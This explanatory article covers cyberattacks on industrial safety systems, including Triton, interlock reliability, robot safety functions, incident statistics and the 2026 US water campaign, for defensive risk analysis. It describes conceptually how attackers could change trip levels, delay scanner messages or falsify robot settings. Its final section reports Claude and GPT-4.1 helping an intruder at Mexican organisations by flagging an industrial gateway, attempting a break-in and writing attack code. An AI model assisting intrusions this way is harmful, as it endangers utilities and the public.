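### Why an attacker can make the probability 1

The formula covers parts that fail by chance. The three channels usually run the same program, which engineers load from one computer. If an intruder changes the trip level in that program from 9 m to 11 m, the sensors still measure correctly and the channels still agree, but none of them stops the pump before the liquid overflows at 10 m. The PFD is now 1, although a technician inspecting the parts would find them all working. A test would reveal the change only if it checked that the pump stops at 9 m.

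Layers can fail together in the same way. Suppose the tank's PLC misses its stop once in 10 years, the operator overlooks one missed stop in 10, and the single-channel interlock fails on one demand in 114. Multiplying these gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.00876 ≈ 0.00009 overflows per year,

or one in about 11,000 years. With two-out-of-three voting it would be one in about 140,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the PLC missed its stop because the level sensor froze, the operator sees the same frozen level and may overlook nearly every such failure. Overflows would then be ten times as frequent, even without an attacker. An attacker who falsifies the level reading and also changes the interlock's program raises both later factors to 1. In the earlier example of a slowly growing bias, only the interlock prevented a spill, so if the attacker also changed its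 trip level, nothing would prevent the spill.

If an attack like this had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it would cause about 140 times as many overflows as random failures would with voting. More reliable sensors would hardly change the total. But nobody can measure the likelihood of an attack the way a manufacturer counts broken sensors.

### Triton

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators named the intruders' malware Triton, after the Schneider Electric Triconex controllers it targeted. It was the first publicly known malware to target industrial safety controllers, according to samvartaka (2018), an analysis first published by the security firm Midnight Blue.

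Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) names the plant in its title, as does a 2019 investigation by E&E News. But Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues write in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that no third party has confidently identified the company. The US indictment does not name the refinery, but according to Hart Energy, the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia.

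The intruders entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall, in May 2017 according to the indictment. In a report cited by Jeffries and colleagues, Mandiant, a security company that investigated the attack, says the intruders were on that network at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes how they then used a data historian and stolen passwords to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. These controllers protected the refinery's burners and sulphur recovery, where a failure could cause an explosion or release toxic gas.

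Each controller had a key switch. Engineers should turn it to "program" only while they load new logic, but staff had left some controllers in that position. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only those controllers. According to CISA, the malware would accept commands whatever the key's position once it was installed. Turning the key back afterwards would therefore not have locked the intruders out, although a full reset would have erased their changes to the controller's memory.

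On 2 June, an early version of the malware accidentally shut down one controller, which stopped the refinery for a week. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and took it to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual and blamed a mechanical fault. The intruders kept their access for another two months and installed a newer version of the malware.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system shut the process down again. Idaho National Laboratory reports that six controllers started a shutdown, while E&E News reports that two shutdown systems acted and at least six controllers were infected. The control-room staff noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant.

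The controllers' self-checks caused the shutdown. Each controller has three processors, which run the same program, compare their data and outvote a processor that disagrees. The intruders had not kept the three processors consistent, and the processors reportedly failed one of these comparisons, so the controllers went to their safe state. The check, which was designed to catch broken parts, exposed the malware, but it might have missed malware that changed all three processors in the same way.

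After the August shutdown, engineers found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of the company, then discovered the malware. When the plant's security staff began sending login codes to employees' phones, the intruders changed the phone numbers on file to capture the codes. Some weeks later, according to Dark Reading, they searched a file server for records of how the refinery had responded to the shutdown.

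Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the August shutdown lasted 10 days and cost $938,000 in revenue. That figure is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's description of a complete shutdown of the facility. E&E News reports that the company sells more than $9 billion of products a year, which is about $250 million every 10 days. It also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which fits the lower loss better but may not explain the whole gap.

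The laboratory also lists 41 signs of the intrusion that preceded the August shutdown and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. But its analysts knew what to look for, whereas the specialists who examined the controller in June had ordinary reasons to suspect a broken part.

### What the intruders wanted

The malware gave the intruders a way to load code later that would damage the refinery, but nobody has recovered any such code. *TRITON* (Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano, 2018) describes a laboratory test in which a harmful program ran on a safety controller. The test confirms that the method could work, but not that the intruders had a program ready.

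The attackers could have shut down the refinery from its ordinary control system, which they had already reached, according to Tripwire's account of findings by FireEye, Mandiant's parent company. Their decision to target the safety controllers as well is the best evidence that they wanted more than a shutdown. They also tried several times to load specific logic into those controllers instead of halting them. FireEye nevertheless had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident, according to a passage quoted in Security Affairs.

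US prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, in an indictment made public in March 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, he and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally. The department says an indictment is only an allegation.

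samvartaka calls the original intent "speculative". The intruders may have been preparing for a conflict that never came, and some observers told E&E News that the refinery could have been a place to practise before attacking other targets. Later events fit either explanation. FireEye found the same group at a second critical infrastructure site, and US prosecutors allege that the conspirators tried and failed to hack an American refinery owner in 2018.

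In the August shutdown, the fault was in the safety controllers and the refinery itself was running normally, so the evidence does not support E&E News's description of the shutdown as a last effort to prevent a deadly explosion. Disabling the controllers alone would not have caused an explosion, because the intruders would also have had to push the process past a safe limit. CISA thinks it very likely that somebody had developed a separate tool for this, but none has been found.

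Experts also disagree about how much skill and money such an attack takes. A Schneider Electric director described the attackers as having "unlimited resources", and Jeffries and colleagues suspect a state partly because development is so costly. Di Pinto and colleagues argue that creating Triton took far less skill and money than that. The two positions are partly about different tasks. A small team may be able to write malware for a safety controller, but causing an explosion also requires detailed knowledge of the particular refinery. samvartaka points out that attackers would have to learn this again for each plant, because even similar plants differ in scale, design and settings.

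### What weakens independence

Plant owners used to keep safety controllers largely isolated from other systems, but samvartaka describes how they have connected more of them to save money and give managers more data. Jeffries and colleagues blame the Saudi refinery's owner for not properly separating the safety network from the rest of the plant.

The engineering workstation is hard to isolate because engineers need it to program the controllers. A controller can be set to accept commands only from approved network addresses, but the workstation's address is one of them. Newer controllers can require a digital signature on each program, but CISA warns that an attacker who takes over the workstation could use the certificates stored there to sign a malicious program. CISA considers both measures insufficient and recommends several layers of defence to keep attackers from reaching the workstation.

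Maintenance staff can also carry malware past a network barrier. After Triton, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to clean any laptop used on another network before connecting it to the safety network. It also recommended displaying an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode, and removing the key and locking it away. Locking the key away is cheap and would probably have stopped the Triton intruders, but it gives no protection while an engineer is loading a legitimate change.

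An owner might make the older mistake of wiring the tank's PLC and interlock to one level sensor to save the price of a second. A single false reading would then make both respond wrongly, just as one stuck gauge kept all three alarms from sounding at Buncefield.

### Relays, relief valves and mechanical stops

A software interlock stores its limit as a number in a program, which an intruder may be able to change remotely. Other devices set the limit with wires, springs or solid metal.

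| Device | What sets the limit | How someone could change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software interlock | A number in a program | Over the network or at the controller | One change can affect every channel |
| Relay circuit | The wiring between switches | By rewiring the cabinet | Contacts can stick, and complicated rules need many relays |
| Relief valve | The force of a spring | By adjusting the spring or blocking the outlet | It can release only so much, and dirt or corrosion can jam it |
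| Mechanical stop | A solid block in the machine's path | By unbolting it | The limit is the same for every job |

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. The tank's float switch could operate a relay that cuts the pump's power when the level reaches 9 m. Jeffries and colleagues consider relay logic less exposed to cyberattack because it has no program to alter. But the relay has to cut the power itself. If it only sends a signal to a PLC, an intruder can make the PLC ignore the signal.

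A relief valve protects a closed vessel. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside overcomes it, which happens when

p × A > F,

where p is the pressure above that of the outside air, A the area of the valve's disc and F the force of the spring. A disc of 10 cm² that should open at 10 bar needs a spring force of 1,000 newtons. The valve needs no electricity, sensor or operator.

Engineers size a relief valve for the largest flow they expect. An attacker who opened several supply lines at once, which operators would never do, might produce more pressure than the valve can relieve. A relief valve also protects only against excess pressure. The valves at the Israeli food plant opened, but they could not keep liquid out of the compressors.

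Plants have other barriers that do not depend on software. samvartaka lists sacrificial parts, which break before more valuable or dangerous ones do, and enclosures and devices that absorb a blast. These barriers are one reason taking over a safety controller does not automatically lead to a disaster. An outsider cannot judge the danger without knowing which barriers a plant has.

Software interlocks still have advantages. They can combine temperature, pressure and flow in one rule, and they can report their own faults, whereas a jammed relief valve may go unnoticed until somebody tests it. Jeffries and colleagues suggest that additional layers could let an owner keep operating while engineers restore a damaged safety system. That is reasonable only if the remaining layers protect against the same danger. A relief valve would be a poor substitute for an interlock that prevents the release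 of toxic gas, because the valve might release the gas itself.

### Needless shutdowns

An attacker can also misuse a working interlock. If a false reading puts the liquid at 9 m, the tank's interlock shuts off the pump, even if the tank is half empty. This stops the delivery without causing a spill, and it requires less knowledge of the process than causing an overflow.

The voting rule affects how easily this works. The table compares three arrangements, using the failure rate, test interval and common-cause share from the calculation above.

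| Arrangement | PFD from chance failures | False readings needed to prevent a shutdown | False readings needed to cause one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.009 | 1 | 1 |
| Two channels, either of which can stop the pump | 0.0005 | 2 | 1 |
| Three channels, two of which must agree | 0.0007 | 2 | 2 |

Two channels give the lowest probability of failure on demand (PFD), but a single false reading can stop the pump. Adding a third channel makes needless shutdowns harder to cause and raises the PFD only slightly. None of these arrangements protects against an intruder who changes the program in every channel.

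Stopping and restarting a process can be dangerous. Operators have to heat, fill and pressurise equipment again, often with some alarms switched off because readings are not yet normal. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people according to E&E News, happened while operators were restarting a unit.

Repeated shutdowns may lead staff to bypass an interlock themselves. If the tank's interlock stopped every second delivery for no visible reason, a technician might think it was broken and bypass it. An attacker who could falsify the PLC's level reading would then no longer have to change the interlock. The owner could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve every bypass, limiting how long each one lasts, and having somebody watch the level directly while the interlock is bypassed.

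### Interlocks on robots that work near people

Collaborative robots usually work without a fence, so their interlocks have to act while somebody is close. One kind slows or stops the robot when a scanner detects a person nearby. Another stops the arm when it meets unexpected resistance.

The scanner has to detect a person early enough for the robot to stop. Ignoring the margins that engineers add for measurement errors, the distance required is

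S = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d.

Here v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the system's reaction time, t_s the robot's stopping time and d its braking distance. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m per second towards a robot that moves at 1 m per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 m as it brakes, S is 0.89 m.

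If an intruder delays the scanner's signal by half a second, the person and the robot move another 1.3 m closer together before the robot starts to brake. They would collide while the robot was still moving at full speed. Safety networks commonly stop the machine when a message arrives late. Their designers intended this check to catch delays from faulty cables and overloaded networks, so an intruder who can forge messages with correct times may get past it.

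Force limits have a different weak point, which is the tool weight entered in the robot's settings. Many collaborative robots estimate contact force by comparing the measured load on their motors with the load calculated for the arm and its tool. If the settings list a 3 kg tool as 5 kg, the calculated load is about 20 newtons too high. The robot could then press on somebody with an additional 20 newtons in one direction before it stopped. Experiments by Quarta and colleagues on a standard industrial robot make tampering with this setting plausible, but they did not test a collaborative robot's force limit.

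A hard-wired emergency stop does not depend on these settings, but somebody has to press it in time. At the speeds in this example, a person 0.89 m from the robot has about a third of a second.

### Machine learning inside a safety function

A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, stops a machine when anything interrupts a beam. It cannot tell a worker from a cardboard box, so it causes many needless stops. A trained model that recognises people in a camera image could let boxes through, and might also detect a hand where no light beam can reach. This is the main argument for using machine learning in safety functions.

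The main objection is that nobody can calculate the model's PFD from a failure rate. A relay fails because a part wears out, but a model can fail to recognise a person in an unusual posture even when nothing in it has broken. Three copies of the model given the same image would all make the same mistake, so voting between them would not catch it. Models trained separately may also share weaknesses. A retrained copy of Zizzo and colleagues' detector missed most of the attacks that evaded the original.

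An owner could measure the failure rate by testing. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

To be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, the owner would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. That is feasible for a camera system, but the tests have to resemble the situations in which the model will be used, and an attacker looks for situations that the tests did not include.

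ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI used to design safety functions. It lists vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one of the risk factors. The certification company Nemko notes that the report is guidance and not mandatory. A narrower ISO report on machinery (2021) covers only machine learning designed to act within specific limits.

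One design pairs the AI model with a simpler backup that doesn't use AI. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, explains that the backup may perform worse than the model and may even do nothing, if that is safe. For example, a robot might normally adjust its speed to the people the model detects, but stop completely when the backup takes over. Deciding when to switch is difficult. If the system switches when the model's confidence is low, an attacker who makes the model confidently wrong also prevents the switch.

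The system is safer if the model can add stops but never cancel one. At the tank, a model could stop the pump early if it detected a leak, while the ordinary interlock would still act at 9 m. An attacker who misled the model could then make it stop a delivery needlessly or miss a leak, but could not raise the trip level. Ordinary AI controllers also need limits, which are useful only if the model cannot change them.

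ISO and IEC are now turning the guidance into a series of technical specifications. The first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, is meant to contain requirements and was registered as a project in May 2024. The comment period for a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to a description published by BSI, the British standards body, the series will discuss in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

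The hardest cases are those where no conventional sensor can perform the safety function. A light curtain that protects a press can stay in place when a model is added for convenience. But a mobile robot that has to recognise a person lying on the floor among boxes may have no simple backup except driving slowly enough to stop on contact. Its owner then has to choose between a slower robot and a safety function whose failures are harder to predict than a relay's.

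## What recorded attacks have done, and what has limited them

Records of real attacks, as opposed to laboratory tests, describe many delayed deliveries, a few damaged machines and very few injuries. The records are incomplete, and companies that sell security products compile many of them.

### What the yearly count includes

Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells devices that protect plant networks, and ICS STRIVE, an incident database, publish a yearly count of attacks. Their *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count covers deliberate, publicly reported attacks that had a physical effect on manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry, transport or other industrial infrastructure. It excludes attacks on hospitals and shops.

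An attack needs only to delay production to be listed among the 57. One stopped a Norwegian newspaper from printing one edition. Another delayed two flights at a Canadian airport, where intruders had played political messages over the loudspeakers. Attackers changed how water or power equipment ran in only three entries: at a Norwegian dam, a small Polish hydroelectric plant and a Canadian water utility. No entry mentions an injury or damage to a plant's machinery. Ginter's Waterfall blog post *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* is therefore misleading when it says that all 57 attacks "caused real-world damage".

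Nobody can say how many of the 57 were precautionary shutdowns, because 65% of the public reports don't explain how the attack affected operations. In earlier years, the causes split roughly as follows:

- 30% were shutdowns by managers who did not trust their plant's equipment during an attack
- 30% happened because production depended on office computers that the attack had disabled
- 30% involved an attack on the OT itself
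- 10% came from a supplier or customer who had been attacked

If the shares had stayed the same, there would have been about 17 precautionary shutdowns in 2025, but Ginter and colleagues stopped publishing the breakdown because the data no longer support one.

The report's appendix lists every case and attributes 24 attacks to ransomware groups, 11 to hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs), three to states and 19 to unknown attackers. Ransomware therefore accounts for 42% of the total. It is the majority, as Waterfall says, only if ransomware groups also carried out at least five of the 19 attacks by unknown attackers, which is likely.

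In *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025*, Peterson (2026) praises the report for publishing its data and leading with a decrease. He objects to its statement that attacks by states and hacktivists doubled, because the numbers are so small. The total rose from 7 to 14, but state attacks fell from 6 to 3 while hacktivist attacks rose from 1 to 11. He also notes that the previous year's headline figure, a 146% rise in affected sites, came largely from three incidents.

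Ginter and colleagues accept that their count is too low but doubt that many serious attacks stay hidden. They cite a survey by the training organisation SANS in which about 10 of 330 respondents reported an incident that had degraded or stopped an engineering system in the past year. They treat 10 as a small number, but it is about 3% of respondents, and the same rate among 10,000 industrial companies would mean 300 such incidents a year. The survey included accidents and its respondents may not be typical, so it isn't strong evidence for either view. Ginter and colleagues have a better argument, which is that people notice when the power goes out or a large factory closes for weeks.

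### Why experts disagree about damage

In July 2025, Sinclair Koelemij argued that Stuxnet was the only fully documented case of a cyberattack making hardware fail. Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer who writes for Control Global, replied that the security industry overlooks many attacks that caused physical damage.

Weiss's list includes a 2000 attack on a sewage system in Maroochy, Australia, which released more than 250,000 gallons (about 950 m³) of raw sewage, nearly twice the volume of the invented tank. He also lists power cuts in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022, and two Texas water facilities where intruders made water overflow in January 2024. At a paper mill in 2014, a dismissed systems administrator used his remote access to cause more than $1 million in damage to the mill and its operations. Courts convicted the attackers in Maroochy and at the paper mill, so these two cases rest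 on better evidence than a vendor's report.

Most of these cases don't contradict Koelemij, who counts only incidents in which equipment broke and there is a full technical explanation. A sewage spill or a power cut can occur without any hardware failing. Weiss counts physical effects of all kinds, and also includes car makers that programmed engines to cheat on emissions tests, although no outsider attacked those cars.

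At least one of his entries is doubtful. He lists a water pump in the American Midwest that burned out in 2011 after someone in Russia logged in to its control system. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI investigated that year and found no evidence of an intrusion. A contractor for the utility had logged in while on holiday in Russia.

Recorded attacks therefore include several well-documented spills and power cuts but very few well-documented cases of destroyed machinery. The later attack on the Israeli food plant destroyed three compressors, according to one company.

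### Gartner's forecast of deaths

In July 2021, the research company Gartner predicted that by 2025 attackers would have weaponised operational technology (OT) to harm or kill people, and that fatal attacks would cost more than $50 billion by 2023. The public record supports neither forecast. Waterfall's 57 cases for 2025 include no reported injuries, and no death from an attack on industrial OT between July 2021 and 2025 has been publicly confirmed. The patient death linked to the Synnovis attack followed the loss of laboratory computers, not the manipulation of machinery.

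Someone had already caused injuries through OT long before the forecast. In January 2008, according to press reports, a 14-year-old in the Polish city of Łódź used a modified television remote control to switch tram tracks. Four trams derailed and 12 people were injured. He reportedly regarded the trams as a toy and did not mean to hurt anyone. His case shows that the necessary equipment can be cheap, so its cost does not explain why injuries are rare.

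### The main cases by outcome

The table sorts six well-known cases by physical outcome. The evidence for them varies widely in strength, and the two cases with the worst reported damage are among the least well documented.

| Outcome | Case | Reported effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged equipment | German steel mill, reported in 2014 | Massive damage after operators could not shut down a blast furnace properly | A short government account that does not name the mill |
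| Damaged equipment, disputed | Iranian steelworks, 2022 | Fire and spilled molten steel | The attackers' video; the company denied structural damage |
| Unwanted release of water | Norwegian dam, 2025 | Extra flow for four hours | Published flow figures |
| Loss of view and control | Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Disabled control equipment; one steam turbine shut down | Reports by Poland's national response team |
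| Interrupted production | UK gas-turbine plant, 2026 | Four days offline | A brief press mention |
| Loss of view and control, with some physical effects | US water systems, July 2026 | Pump failures, pressure loss and flooding | Federal alerts and local officials |

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security described the steel mill attack in its 2014 annual report. Intruders used deceptive emails to enter the office network, then moved to the production network, where control components began to fail. The office said the intruders knew industrial controls and production processes in detail. It named neither the mill nor the attackers, and no independent investigation has appeared since. Weiss and Koelemij agree that the cause is unproven. Weiss lists it as unknown, and Koelemij says the case could become the second proven hardware failure if independent evidence emerged.

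A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed the attack on Iran's Khuzestan Steel in June 2022 and published a video that appeared to show the fire. The group said it had taken care to protect bystanders. The company's chief executive said the attack had failed to cause structural damage. Reed (2023) summarises an earlier Waterfall report of an attack on an unnamed metals or mining company that caused a fire and damaged equipment. This may be the same event, in which case the report isn't independent confirmation.

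The Norwegian attack is easier to assess because the flow figures are public. According to Ginter and colleagues, intruders used a weak password to reach a control panel at the Lake Risevatnet dam in April 2025. They released an extra 497 litres per second for four hours, about 7,200 m³ in total, which would fill the invented tank 14 times. The river below can carry 20,000 litres per second, so the extra flow took up only about 2.5% of its capacity. The same intrusion could have been dangerous at a dam above a narrow channel with people in it. The main text of Ginter and colleagues' report says that hacktivists "opened floodgates", which suggests a much larger release. Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

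In Poland, the attackers disabled far more equipment but had less physical effect. On 29 December 2025, they damaged the software of control devices at more than 30 small wind and solar sites. They also attacked a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Ginter and colleagues write that electricity and heat supplies continued. They cite the Polish response team's conclusion that losing all the wind and solar sites at once would not have affected the national grid.

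The plant with the steam turbine heats only about 50,000 people, so it is probably a second heating plant that Waterfall's report did not cover. Waterfall first says the attack left the damaged devices permanently unable to start, but later says the Polish report does not establish whether engineers could restore them. If the devices cannot be restored, an owner may have to redesign part of the plant, because manufacturers no longer sell some of the older models.

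Waterfall treated the Polish attack as a near miss and left it out of the 57, but included the attack that stopped a Norwegian newspaper from being printed. A tally of physical consequences can therefore fall in a year when attackers break into systems that are more important, so it is a poor measure of how much damage they could do.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* mentions that attackers took a UK gas-turbine plant offline for four days during the six months before the article was published. Little else about the attack is public. The article doesn't name the plant or explain whether the attackers damaged the turbine or the owner stopped it as a precaution.

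### The US water campaign of July 2026

In late July, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the town's water treatment plant was not working. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* reports that the town asked its about 1,700 residents to save water and drew on a reserve tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, briefly declared a state of emergency. Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a short boil-water advisory after a pumping station failed at night.

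The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert dated 30 July, attributes the incidents to intruders who reached internet-connected PLCs and changed their addresses and passwords, so staff could no longer monitor or command the equipment. The utilities reported flooding and pressure loss, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites.

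Reports give very different totals for this campaign, mainly because they count different things.

- **States with reported incidents:** The FBI and EPA knew of utilities in at least seven states. A week later, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) gave the higher figure, citing unnamed sources.
- **Systems in single states:** Minnesota's IT agency said that attackers had targeted more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July, according to TechInformed's *Water cyberattacks span at least seven states, disrupt operations*. Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks Target Water Systems in Multiple States* (2026) adds nine systems in Michigan.
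- **Systems across the country:** CISA observed activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems during the whole of July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026).

These figures are compatible. The number of states probably grew as more utilities came forward, and CISA's total covers the whole month and includes systems that attackers targeted but did not disrupt. Some press reports confused utilities with states or systems. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) says seven utilities had been hit, but the federal alert refers to utilities in at least seven states. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) counts CISA's 100 systems as utilities, although one utility can own several systems.

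CISA said none of the attacks caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that officials had no evidence of unsafe drinking water. Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. Both assessments can be right because the campaign was unusually wide but each interruption was short.

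Many officials and experts suspect Iran of the attacks, but when NPR published its article on 12 August, the US government had not publicly named an attacker and no group had claimed responsibility. An unnamed expert told NPR of intelligence linking the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The National Rural Water Association's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*, written with CISA, says attribution is pending and the timing coincides with known Iranian-affiliated activity. On 20 August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the link to Iran as suspected.

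### False readings on operator displays

US agencies have gone further in attributing the earlier tampering with control programs and operator displays. CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with the FBI and other agencies, blames an Iranian-affiliated group for it. The agencies published the advisory on 7 April and updated it on 22 July, days before the wave of attacks on water systems. The original named controllers from one manufacturer, while the update names three manufacturers and says controllers from others may be affected.

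According to the update, the activity caused operational disruption and financial loss in only "a few cases". In the other cases, staff may have noticed the false data in time, or the data may not have affected a decision. Help Net Security reports that the group has targeted government facilities, water systems and energy companies since at least March.

The advisory confirms that attackers have shown false data to operators at working American facilities, but it does not establish that false data led an operator to damage anything. The July attackers mostly cut off contact between staff and controllers. This was easier to notice than false data, and staff who lost contact with a controller knew to go to the pump.

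### Spoofed sensors, misled AI models and injuries

Of the 57 attacks in 2025, one involved a spoofed sensor, none is known to have involved a manipulated AI model, and none caused a reported injury. In the spoofing attack, false satellite-positioning signals misled the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground in the Red Sea. Waterfall attributes the grounding to a state, but says different people blame the Houthis, Iran or Israel for the false signals in the area.

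None of the six cases in the table above is known to involve any of the three, although the altered control programs in the US water campaign could in principle have affected readings. Stuxnet replayed recorded readings to hide its sabotage, but Iran's uranium plant had no machine-learning model for them to affect.

During Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, radiation monitors around Chernobyl reported dose rates three to 600 times higher than normal. Weiss says hackers falsified the readings and kept Ukrainian forces out of the area, but the International Atomic Energy Agency and others attributed the rise to radioactive dust stirred up by Russian vehicles. If Weiss is right, false data influenced military decisions without damaging any equipment.

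No known public account traces damage at a plant to a manipulated AI model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are impractical, because few plants let a trained model control machinery, most public reports in 2025 did not explain how the attack worked, and investigators may not check whether someone had misled a model. Attackers have also had little need to manipulate a model, for example by corrupting its training data, since a weak password can be enough to let them open a valve.

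### Knowing how to break a process

Two pieces of malware that researchers described in 2026 reflected very different levels of process knowledge, the understanding of an industrial process that an attacker needs to damage it.

Security researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered fast16, malware whose main components date from 2005. According to Help Net Security, it changes the results of engineering simulation software and never touches machinery, so engineers receive wrong answers with no sign of a fault. Symantec found that parts of it act only on simulations of explosions and compression, and that one part acts only when a simulated material becomes as dense as the compressed uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. Its makers must have understood weapon design well enough to avoid altering other calculations.

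fast16 is close to the attacks on AI models described earlier, although the simulations it alters use physical equations. An engineer who trusts a false result may build a device that doesn't work. The code is good evidence of what its makers knew, but it does not show that any weapons programme suffered a failure because of it.

ZionSiphon, the failed malware for Israeli water plants, had a working component for spreading through USB sticks. But Darktrace, a security company, found that the malware's functions for communicating with industrial equipment were incomplete and that the one meant to raise chlorine and pressure only added text to a file. ZionSiphon also had an error that made it delete itself, but fixing that would not have supplied the missing functions. Darktrace's statement that the malware could have done real damage if activated would therefore be true only of a finished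 version.

The contrast supports, but doesn't prove, the view that physical attacks are limited by how well attackers understand the process, because ZionSiphon may have been an early draft or a piece of propaganda. The German steel mill attack fits the pattern, since the attackers had expert knowledge according to the government account. The attack on the Israeli food plant's compressors also fits.

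The need for process knowledge seems to limit deliberate destruction much more than simple disruption. Opening a valve at the dam takes no understanding of hydrology, and in the water campaign, the July attackers disrupted pumps by locking out their operators. Whether simple disruption causes damage depends on the plant.

### Motives, margins and manual control

Attackers also choose not to cause physical harm. Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington argues in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that organised criminals want money, and that hurting people is bad for business. States may fear retaliation. Ginter and colleagues add that states save their most valuable tools for important occasions and use the cheapest method that works, so past attacks probably understate what states can do.

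Internet traffic also suggests that attackers read data from controllers far more often than they try to change it. Help Net Security reports that the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025. All the attempts to write data came from a single machine. The count covers one kind of industrial communication, and attackers may read data to prepare for a later attack.

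Spare physical capacity and manual control limited the effects of several recorded attacks after the intruders had succeeded. The Norwegian river had room for the extra water, and Braham had a reserve tank and workers who could run the pump by hand. The FBI and EPA say the effects at each utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation. In 2025, an attack blocked Russia's national system for certifying animal products, and some meat plants had automated their paperwork so thoroughly that they had no manual procedure to use instead, according to Ginter and colleagues.

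None of these limits is permanent. A group that wants to kill people won't be deterred by bad publicity, and a dry summer can empty a reserve tank. Dragos claims that several groups are now studying control loops inside plants, which it calls "the removal of the last practical barrier" to causing physical consequences. Dragos sells protection against such groups, and its evidence doesn't fully support the claim that the last barrier is gone. An attacker who has copied a plant's control diagrams has made progress, but still has to work out what would break and how the interlocks would respond.

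### Whether AI supplies the missing knowledge

Language models contain a great deal of published engineering knowledge, so they might give an unskilled attacker the expertise that ZionSiphon's developers lacked. The first well-documented test of this in a real intrusion took place in Mexico, where an unidentified attacker broke into nine government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One victim was the water utility that serves Monterrey.

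The attacker was looking for data to steal and did not know that the utility's network led to industrial equipment. Help Net Security reports that Claude told the attacker about the equipment and identified a gateway to it as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to break in, but its password guesses failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway. Claude had also written a 17,000-line program for the attacker and improved it during the intrusion.

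WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the models made known methods of attacking industrial systems much faster but produced no new ones. In the Monterrey case, ordinary good passwords kept the attacker out, which doesn't support the claim, made to WaterWorld by the head of the security company Red Sift, that AI lowers the barrier to entry "almost to zero". The model did recognise an industrial gateway and explain why it mattered, which is a small but real part of the knowledge an attacker needs.

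Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 19 August, CISA, the FBI and other US agencies warned of attackers using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers in sectors including water, energy, food production and manufacturing. Some of the tools resembled legitimate monitoring software and could read and change a controller's data and program. The agencies think the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. The article reports no physical damage.

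An attacker could learn a lot about one particular process by reading its controller's program and data over several weeks, but that would give defenders time to notice. Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes such attacks easier but that the remedy is still for owners to remove the path to the controller.

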